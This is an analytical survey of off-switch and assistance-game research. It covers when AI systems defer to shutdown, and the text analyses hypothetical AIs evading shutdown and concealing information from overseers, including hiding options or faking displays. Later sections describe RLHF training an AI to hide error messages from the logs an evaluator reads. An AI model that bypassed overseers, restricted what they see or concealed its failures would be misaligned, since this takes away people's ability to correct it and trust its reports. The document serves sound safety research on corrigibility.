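In the inspection game, the human chose whether to check the AI's work. A capable AI may be able to stop the human from intervening at all, for instance by disabling its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would prefer to leave the switch working. Their model is a simple assistance game, in which the human and the AI share one goal but only the human knows what it is. An AI with a fixed goal of its own usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off, but an AI that wants whatever the human wants may have a reason to accept shutdown.

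### Why an unsure AI defers to a perfect judge

The AI is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

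Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The AI's gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so the first term becomes the average of max{U, 0}. This average can't be lower than E[U] or 0, so Δ is never negative. If the AI thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is above zero and deferring is the single best choice.

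Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is considering booking a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Deferring to the user is worth 18, because the user approves 60% of the time and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the AI is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel. Deferring is still better, but only slightly, with an average value of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

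The human's decision has to depend on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, deferring would never be better than both acting and shutting down. The human must also know everything relevant that the AI knows. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, even AIs that assist perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown when there is private information.

### What human error does to the result

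Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent human error by logit choice between allowing the action, worth U, and stopping it, worth 0. (They write β for the reciprocal of the rationality parameter.) If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which matters more when the AI is unsure. The second is the loss overrides would cause if they were random.

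In a constructed example, the human's rationality is β = 1, and the AI expects the action to be worth 1, with standard deviation σ. If σ = 2, the AI gains 0.21 by deferring to the human. If σ = 1, deferring would lose it 0.13, so it acts without deferring. An AI that is certain the action is good never gains by deferring, and it loses whenever the human might wrongly stop it.

Sometimes the AI is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers can't secure deference just by making an AI as unsure as possible, because such an AI can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's numerical results, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but reduced that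 value, and reduced it more when the AI had more actions to choose from.

### A human who is right with probability p

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal distribution and logit choice. They call a human p-rational who picks the better of the two options, allow or stop, with probability p. Game theory usually assumes rational players, so they represent this human as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is the true one, u, with probability p and its opposite, −u, otherwise. With only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one, as a player with utility −u would. The AI doesn't know whether the other player wants the same thing it does (u) or is its opponent in a zero-sum game (−u).

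Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to describe a fallible person as someone who minimises utility. As a calculating device it seems harmless, and it leads to a simple rule. Let P be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit if it is good, and L its average harm if it is bad. Acting beats deferring when

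P × Pr(human stops it, if good) × G > (1 − P) × Pr(human stops it, if bad) × L.

The left side is the benefit the human would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm the human would prevent. The rule is exact only if the chance of error doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. Logit choosers make fewer serious mistakes, so deferring to them is more valuable than the rule implies.

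In a constructed example, the action is worth +10 with probability P and −10 otherwise, and the human judges rightly with probability p in either case. Then:

- acting yields 10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10;
- deferring yields 10Pp − 10(1 − P)(1 − p) = 10(P + p − 1).

Deferring therefore yields 10(p − P) more than acting. An AI that is 90% sure defers only to a human who is right at least 90% of the time. (The AI also prefers deferring to switching itself off if p is at least 1 − P.)

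| AI's confidence in the action | Acting | Deferring, human right 80% of the time | Deferring, human right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

As AIs become more accurate, their confidence in an action will more often exceed the human's reliability, p, and they will have less reason to defer. The human benefits if that confidence is justified. But an overconfident AI will also defer less, because it compares p with its own confidence. Suppose an AI is 99% sure of actions that are good only 70% of the time, and the human is right 90% of the time. The AI acts, expecting a payoff of 9.8, but gets 4 on average. Deferring would have yielded 6.

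Higher stakes favour deference. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, an AI that is 90% sure its action is good will no longer act on its own. It defers to a human who is right more than 53% of the time, and otherwise switches itself off.

The direction of the human's errors also matters. With stakes of 10 and an AI that is 90% sure, as before, bypassing the human is worth 8. If the human stops every bad action but also blocks 15% of the good ones, deferring is worth 7.65, so the AI bypasses them. If the human approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 8, so the AI has no reason to bypass them. An AI may therefore leave the off switch alone because the overseer never uses it, so a working switch is only weak evidence that oversight is effective.

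### Following orders or following intentions

In the off-switch game, the human makes only one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a series of orders from a human who makes logit choices. The AI infers the human's tastes from all the orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one. Milli and colleagues prove that an AI with a correct model of the human, acting on the average of its beliefs about those tastes, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best. The less rational the human, the more the AI eventually gains from disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

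A false model of the human can reverse this advantage. In simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action, an AI whose model left out some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an AI that considers only price and travel time might treat a user's refusal of cheap flights as a mistake when the user is trying to reduce emissions. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the AI more obedient, and it still eventually learned the human's preferences.

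A wrong estimate of the human's β can also change what the best-performing AI does. A simpler AI avoids this problem by ignoring prior beliefs and adopting whichever tastes make the human's orders most probable. A wrong β then only scales the estimated tastes, so the same action still ranks highest. This AI also follows the first order it receives if some possible set of tastes would make that order the best one.

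Milli and colleagues use this property as a warning signal. The AI obeys for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each order had that order come first. If it often would not have, this suggests that its model is missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this AI did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues recommend that AIs err on the side of obedience for now.

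### Learning from past choices

Benavoli and colleagues combine this kind of learning with the off switch in a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player responds. The human's private information, or type, consists of their tastes and their degree of bounded rationality, modelled as random noise in each judgment. The message is a record of the human's past choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The AI uses this record to estimate the human's utility function and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. It then considers a new recipe and can make it, keep the old one, or defer to the human.

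Let m be the advantage that the AI expects the new option to have over the old one, s the standard deviation of that estimate, and η the standard deviation of the human's noise about each option. Measured from the value of the old option, deferring is worth

mΦ(m/v) + (s²/v)φ(m/v), with v = √(s² + 2η²),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The AI defers if this is at least as large as both m and 0. In a constructed example with m = 1 and η = 1, deferring is worth 1.26 when s = 2 but only 0.91 when s = 1. If further choices reduce s and leave m unchanged, the AI at some point stops deferring. The better it knows the human's tastes, the less it gains by asking a human who still makes mistakes.

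The AI can learn less about the human's bounded rationality from past choices than the description of types suggests, because Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players already know the amount of noise. The AI therefore never has to work out whether a strange choice comes from unusual tastes or poor judgment.

In another version, the human can't rank two options whose utilities are too close, and picks both. Deferring then has a set of possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for imprecision, and the AI can compare either the worst or the best of them with its other options. It defers less often if it uses the worst. An AI that knows the human's tastes exactly has a reason to bypass the human only when the options are close, but it would always have a reason if the human's choices were randomly noisy instead. A person may also be unable to compare options because they have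 several competing utilities, such as taste and health. Benavoli and colleagues expect an AI to defer more often in this case, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

An AI defers even less when each message carries a penalty, and if it has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which the AI saw 30 noisy choices. An AI that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while three methods that tracked uncertainty produced decisions similar to one another, including some deferrals. This supports building AIs that represent their own uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how often they would defer to real people, whose errors may not resemble random noise.

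### Neth's objections and the possible replies

Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee deference, for two reasons. The first is that an AI may not value learning. The original result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never has negative value for a lone decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic AI should allow for some chance that it will fail to update correctly. Any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

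The other reason is that human signals can mislead. People lie, deceive themselves or fail to make themselves clear. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and the user's answer is wrong with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below the 40 from booking at once when ε exceeds about 1.2%. This AI is 90% sure, yet it bypasses a user who is right 98% of the time. The constructed example set the bar at 90% because its gains and losses were equal. Here, wrongly rejecting a good hotel loses 45 on average, while wrongly accepting a bad one loses only 5.

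An AI can value information and still refuse to defer, because deferring also lets the user make the decision. If the AI could hear the user's answer and then choose for itself, it would lose nothing by listening. With ε at 2%, however, it would book the hotel whatever the user said.

There seems to be no published reply to Neth, but Neth answers several objections in the paper. One is that an AI should not defer when the human is probably wrong, which is also the view of Milli and colleagues. Neth accepts this for an AI with sensible prior beliefs. But the off-switch game was meant to keep humans in control without anyone having to specify the AI's goals correctly, and Neth's most important argument seems to be that specifying its prior beliefs correctly is probably just as hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related problem, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance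 Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour doesn't protect anyone, because it is sure about the paperclips.

Another objection is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth replies that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic, and that misleading signals are common. In an example from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it won't ask them. But the 1.2% threshold comes from a hotel example in which little harm is possible. An AI that took a possible catastrophe into account would tolerate many more human errors before bypassing the human. Neth's argument therefore shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail.

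*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the human in their model is the AI's only source of information. With other sources, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the AI's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and on where else it can get information.

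One way to avoid this dependence is to make the AI value deference for its own sake. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI several separate goals in strict order of priority, including deference and preserving access to the switch, and proves that such an AI accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would probably care whether it evades an order that expresses them. In the off-switch game, however, the AI cares only about the outcome. Adding a penalty of 1 for bypassing the user in Neth's hotel example would raise the error rate that the AI tolerates from 1.2% to 3.7%. The AI would defer more often, but designers would have to give it this aversion to bypassing the user and decide how strong to make it.

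### Acting or asking, trusting or overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to many steps and leaves out uncertainty about preferences. At each step, a trained AI with fixed behaviour proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
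| AI acts | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human may replace it or shut the AI down |

The human can't override an AI that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati did this on purpose, to isolate the AI's incentive to ask.

Their main guarantee concerns an AI that switches from asking to acting in one situation while the human's behaviour stays the same. If the switch doesn't lower the AI's own long-run value, it doesn't lower the human's either. The proof assumes that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which the players' values have the form

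V_AI = F + A(human's policy) and V_H = F + B(AI's policy).

F is a shared function of both policies. When only the AI changes its policy, A stays the same, so the AI's gain equals the change in F. The human's gain is the same change in F plus the change in B. The "ask-burden" assumption requires that B doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting, which rules out humans who benefit from being asked in ways not included in F. Therefore, if the AI's gain from this switch isn't negative, the human's gain can't be negative either.

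The guarantee holds for any fixed human policy, however irrational, and doesn't involve β or beliefs. But it compares the true values of acting and asking, so it doesn't protect the human from an AI that wrongly believes acting is better.

It also requires the players' goals to agree closely. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the human and the AI the same reward, which makes the result trivial because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the human can only trust the AI or shut it down, but they assume that the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. This excludes actions that the AI values and the human would hate.

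A weaker guarantee holds when the players' rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a common reward at every step, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative to the current one's. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40. Reaching the goal in the paper's first test is worth only 10, so small disagreements can make the guarantee very weak over long periods.

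A stronger result holds when the two players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If any pair of policies is completely safe, one such pair has the lowest oversight penalty, and neither player can reduce that penalty by changing policy alone without giving up safety.

In their first test, Overman and Bayati trained an AI to cross a grid and then put lava on its usual routes. The simulated human recognised immediate danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. The AI and the simulated human learned separately from the same reward. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. A less capable overseer can therefore be useful if it recognises danger reliably.

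The other test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first trade without an amount. Two separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. In scenarios held back from training, the AI asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones, and the simulated human's choices closely matched the AI's. However, the rules of the task made the outcome safe whenever the AI asked and the human oversaw, whereas a real overseer could wrongly approve a risky action.

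## An assistant that knows more than the human and affects what the human sees

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. But a capable AI often knows things the human doesn't, because it has read the code or inspected the machine, and it may control how much of this the human sees. For example, AI assistants already search the web and return only a summary. Most models of this situation still assume a shared goal and a perfectly rational human, so the players differ in what they can see rather than in their rationality, β.

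### Assistance games with partial observability

In an assistance game, the goal that only the human knows can be written as a parameter θ of the shared reward. As *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out, θ can represent any goal, such as a set of tests that a finished program should pass. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the version with partial observability, which consists of:

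- a set of states, and the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the two players' actions, a_H and a_A;
- the shared reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ);
- the probability O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A) that the human observes o_H and the AI observes o_A;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, and a weight γ on later rewards.

Because O depends on a_A, the AI's actions can change what the human sees. An optimal policy pair consists of one plan for each player, which together give the highest expected total reward. Both plans are chosen as if by a single planner in advance, including any conventions the players use to interpret each other. No efficient algorithm can find such a pair in every game.

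### Why an optimal AI sometimes bypasses a rational human

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* applies this framework to shutdown. The human and the AI each observe something about the state. Then, as in the original game, the AI acts at once, switches itself off, or waits without penalty for the human's decision.

In the paper's main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Their operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

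| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so they stop it. A human on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they allow it. Over the four equally likely cases, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

With legacy code, this human gets both decisions wrong by stopping it on version 1.0, where it works, and allowing it on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting therefore yields −0.5 on average, while running the code without asking yields 1. With modern code, the human gets both decisions right, so waiting yields 2.5 and running it without asking yields 0. The optimal AI runs legacy code at once and waits with modern code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than any other policy pair achieves.

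The human reasons perfectly here and still makes bad decisions about legacy code, because they can't see which kind of code it is. If the AI could tell them, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2.

The paper also proves that if the AI's observation adds no information about the state beyond the human's observation, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. The original off-switch game is an example. Conversely, it proves that if the human's observation adds no information beyond the AI's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

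### How more information or communication can reduce deference

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the file game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, they allow the code only on version 2.0. The AI always waits for their decision, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, they can also allow code B on version 1.1. But if the AI kept waiting with code A, the human would wrongly allow code A on 1.1 too. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, which raises the average payoff to 1.33. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that learns more defers to the human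 more often.

A limited communication channel can have the same effect. This constructed example adapts one from the paper but raises one payoff, because always waiting would otherwise tie for best. The AI sees which of three types of job it has, and the human sees which of four equally likely systems they are using.

| | Type 1 (25%) | Type 2 (25%) | Type 3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
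| System 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| System 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| System 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

With no channel, the AI does best by always waiting. The human allows the job only on system 4, and the average payoff is 7.5.

Suppose the AI can first send one of two words. It uses them to tell the human whether the job is type 1 or type 2, and it runs type 3 jobs without asking, for a payoff of 9.88. If it waited every time, type 3 would have to share a word with another type, and the payoff would be at most 9.75. Adding the two-word channel thus cuts the AI's rate of deference from 100% to 50%. A third word restores the rate to 100%, because the AI can then name every type, and the payoff rises to 10.38.

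Letting the players communicate more never lowers their payoff, but the AI's deference can fall before it rises as communication increases. The paper shows in general that a single extra message can change an AI from one that always waits into one that almost never does. Restricting the human's messages can also reduce deference. In one of the paper's examples, the AI waits in 40% of cases if the human can send one bit of information, and in 20% if they can send nothing.

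All of these humans make the best use of what they know. The paper also considers a human who ignores what the AI's decision to wait implies about the AI's observation, much like the step-1 player in models of limited reasoning. For this human, extra information can lower the payoff itself. In the example, seeing a precise signal lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because the human becomes more cautious about a case that the AI would have screened for them. An AI helping this human could therefore prefer them to see less.

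### Three reasons to restrict what the human sees

Emmons and colleagues study that preference directly. By their definition, an AI's action interferes with the human's observations if another available action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first.

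An AI with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees if the human plays optimally. Suppose the AI installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment that yields 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected payoff is −0.5, so the human wouldn't run it. The optimal AI turns logging on, even though the log sometimes reveals that the installation failed. The human then runs the experiment only when the software works, which raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5.

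An AI that knows something it can't say may have an incentive to hide other information. For example, a human lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and picks one to install. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and all it can do is hide versions from the list. In every optimal pair of human and AI policies, the AI hides some versions. If one of three available versions is compatible, the human picks it a third of the time when shown the full list and every time when shown the filtered one. This human plays optimally and can take the list at face value.

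An assistant can change what a human sees to find out what the human wants. This can help because some people choose whatever is best for them immediately and won't give up any reward to signal their preferences. In another example, a human picks one of two computers for a job, and the AI later picks one for them. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers in the current choice are CPU machines, so the choice would reveal only the preferred brand. If the AI makes one of them look like a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals the more important preference.

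In the paper, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right kind of computer is worth 10 later. If every preference is equally likely, an honest display yields 1 now and 5 later on average, for a total of 6. The false display yields 0.5 now and 10 later, or 10.5.

A human playing optimally could get the same 10.5 without interference by agreeing with the AI beforehand that picking the computer on the left means "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the human would have to follow a prearranged code instead of their immediate preferences.

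**Making the choice easier.** A human who makes logit choices may do better with less information even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't. This human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are:

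- manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86;
- summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93.

The summary works better than the manual because it hides that some choices matter little. A human who knows that only 1 is at stake chooses wrongly 27% of the time, but one who expects 4 does so less than 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formula does not include length or difficulty. The result depends instead on the assumption that people make more mistakes when they think less is at stake.

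With these payoffs, the manual is better if β is below about 0.77. Above that, the summary is better, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as β becomes very large. The incentive therefore doesn't grow steadily as people become less rational.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product. The AI saw the second number for some of them and could hide products from the human. When the AI saw none of the second numbers, each hidden product lowered the average payoff. The more of them it saw, the more it gained by hiding products. When it saw two of them and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for the human.

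The average payoff can be calculated exactly for the two extremes of this last case. If the human chooses at random, hiding four products raises it from 1.00 to 1.21. If the human always picks the best visible product, hiding one product raises it from 1.33 to 1.35, but hiding four lowers it to 1.21.

### Which channels remove the incentive

A channel helps if it carries the information that the AI would otherwise convey or discover by interfering. The table shows whether a channel helps in each of the three examples, assuming that sending a message carries no penalty and that messages can include everything the sender knows.

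| Human | Why the AI interferes | Do messages from the AI remove the incentive? | Do messages about the human's preferences remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays optimally | To pass on private information | Yes | No |
| Looks only at immediate outcomes | To learn preferences | No | Yes |
| Makes logit choices | To make the choice easier | No | No |

Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any game of this kind, the AI has no need to interfere with what the human sees if the human chooses without error and there are communication channels in both directions. This holds even if the human takes observations at face value and looks only at immediate outcomes. In the logit example, a channel wouldn't help because neither player has anything to tell the other.

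Emmons and colleagues expect some interference to remain useful even when an AI can send text, because real messages take time and people may misunderstand them. Benavoli and colleagues model messages that carry a penalty, and conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise communication with the AI.

### How this fits with the value of information

Free information never hurts a lone decision-maker, but it can hurt players in a game unless they share a goal and play optimally. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* uses earlier work in game theory to show that the best payoff such players can achieve never falls when either player's observations become more informative.

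The CUDA example, where the AI helps by removing items from a list, is only an apparent exception. A human who knows the AI's policy learns from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not reveal. Emmons and colleagues therefore apply their definition to whole policies as well as to single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere. If a policy withheld information, the AI could switch to a more informative one, and the human could privately add back the noise that the switch removed and act as before.

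This argument requires a human who can disregard or reinterpret information. The human who looks only at immediate outcomes won't use a code that sacrifices reward now. The logit chooser can't decide to ignore how little is at stake, so extra information can raise their error rate.

### When the human misses what a request means

Optimal play also requires the human to understand what the AI's behaviour implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a lack of this understanding can cause harm that both players want to avoid. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so they expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3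 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would know to stop the robot whenever it asked. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the operator having the values given above. On average, this shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. Tong also finds that over repeated rounds, the operator can reach the right belief by watching outcomes or learning from earlier requests, although a request affects oversight only from the next round.

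*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a human and an AI could learn to coordinate when only the human sees the state and the AI sees only the human's action. With its algorithms, their average payoff over T rounds is at least about 63% of the best pair of policies' payoff, minus a shortfall that shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). If the two agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions encode instructions, the shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2). But the human has to follow a learning algorithm too, which real users may not do.

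*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that AIs that would each defer to a human when acting alone may not defer as a group. If the payoffs of two AIs add up, the pair defers if and only if each would defer alone. This equivalence can fail when the value of one AI's action depends on the other's action.

Nayebi proposes ranking deference above the task. This avoids the dependence on optimal play, but it can lower the payoff. In the file game, an AI that always waited would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's list of goals also includes truthfulness, and if the AI could truthfully report the code type, the payoff would be 2 with no loss of control.

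### What withheld information says about an AI's aims

These results show that a shared goal doesn't guarantee openness or acceptance of shutdown, but not how often a helpful AI would have a reason to hide something. The examples are small games built to prove that an effect is possible, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* leaves open whether similar cases are common in the real world. It also warns that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one they want.

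Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. A real user may not know the policy. If they see the fake GPU machine and believe the display, they form a false belief, even though the AI is acting for their benefit.

Withholding information is weak evidence that an AI is hostile if helpful AIs also have reasons to do it. Suppose one AI in ten is hostile, and that hostile AIs hide something in 80% of tasks and helpful ones in 40%. Discovering that an AI has hidden something then raises the probability that it is hostile only from 10% to 18%. If better communication channels cut the rate among helpful AIs to 2%, the same discovery would raise the probability to 82%. Better channels would mean that helpful AIs needed to hide less and that hiding was stronger evidence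 of hostility, unless hostile AIs responded by hiding less often or more skilfully. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also tell users when they are restricting information and let them override the restriction.

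## An evaluator with a mistaken picture of what the AI did

In an assistance game, the AI has the same goal as the human by definition. Developers of real systems have to train such a goal into the AI, and a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the AI's outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. But people can judge only what they believe happened. If an AI says it has fixed a program and the evaluator doesn't notice that the fix failed, the evaluator's approval trains the AI to do the same again.

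### Ratings that rest on beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an AI that sees everything relevant and an evaluator who sees only part of it. A history h is a full course of events, and G(h) is its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and holds a belief B(h|o) about which history produced it. The observation therefore appears to be worth

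V(o) = Σ B(h|o) G(h).

The evaluator makes logit choices between observations, based on these apparent values. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. With enough comparisons, noise in the choices stops mattering, because for any β above zero the choice frequencies determine the difference in apparent value between two observations. The AI then learns to maximise V, when it should maximise G. More ratings, or a more consistent evaluator, would only help it learn V more accurately.

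Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong, both by comparing the trained AI with one that best serves the evaluator's true values. The overestimation error is the average amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counting all other cases as zero. The underestimation error is the average amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, calculated the same way.

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained AI has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
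- Overjustification means that it has a lower underestimation error but a lower true value. The AI gives up something the evaluator wants in order to make a good impression.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but spends the whole hour on last week's work. This leaves the advisor better informed but wastes the meeting.

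They prove that if the same history always produces the same observation, an AI that looks best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best AI that doesn't look best. The definitions of these two failures refer only to errors and values, so an AI can meet them without intending to deceive anyone.

### Hidden errors and needless proof

In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install the CUDA software. The evaluator reads only the log. The AI can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, while a successful installation always appears in it. With the settings that Lang and colleagues use in their experiments, the outcomes have these true values:

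- drivers only: 1;
- drivers and CUDA: 11;
- CUDA fails and the log shows it: −4;
- CUDA fails and the AI hides it: −5.

If a log mentions only the drivers, the AI may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure has probability q values such a log at (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q. The table gives the value of each plan in two situations.

| AI's plan after installing the drivers | True value, CUDA works 50% of the time | Apparent value, q = 50% | True value, CUDA works 10% of the time | Apparent value, q = 90% |
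|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the AI should try it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator whenever 1 − 6q is above −4, where q is the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log concealing a failure. Training therefore favours logging errors only when q is above about 83%.

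When CUDA rarely works, the AI should stop after installing the drivers, but an evaluator who is 90% suspicious would penalize it for the silent log. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just so that the log shows the failure. This overjustification lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. A more trusting evaluator would not fix this, because below 83% suspicion the AI goes back to hiding errors. If CUDA works less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right plan.

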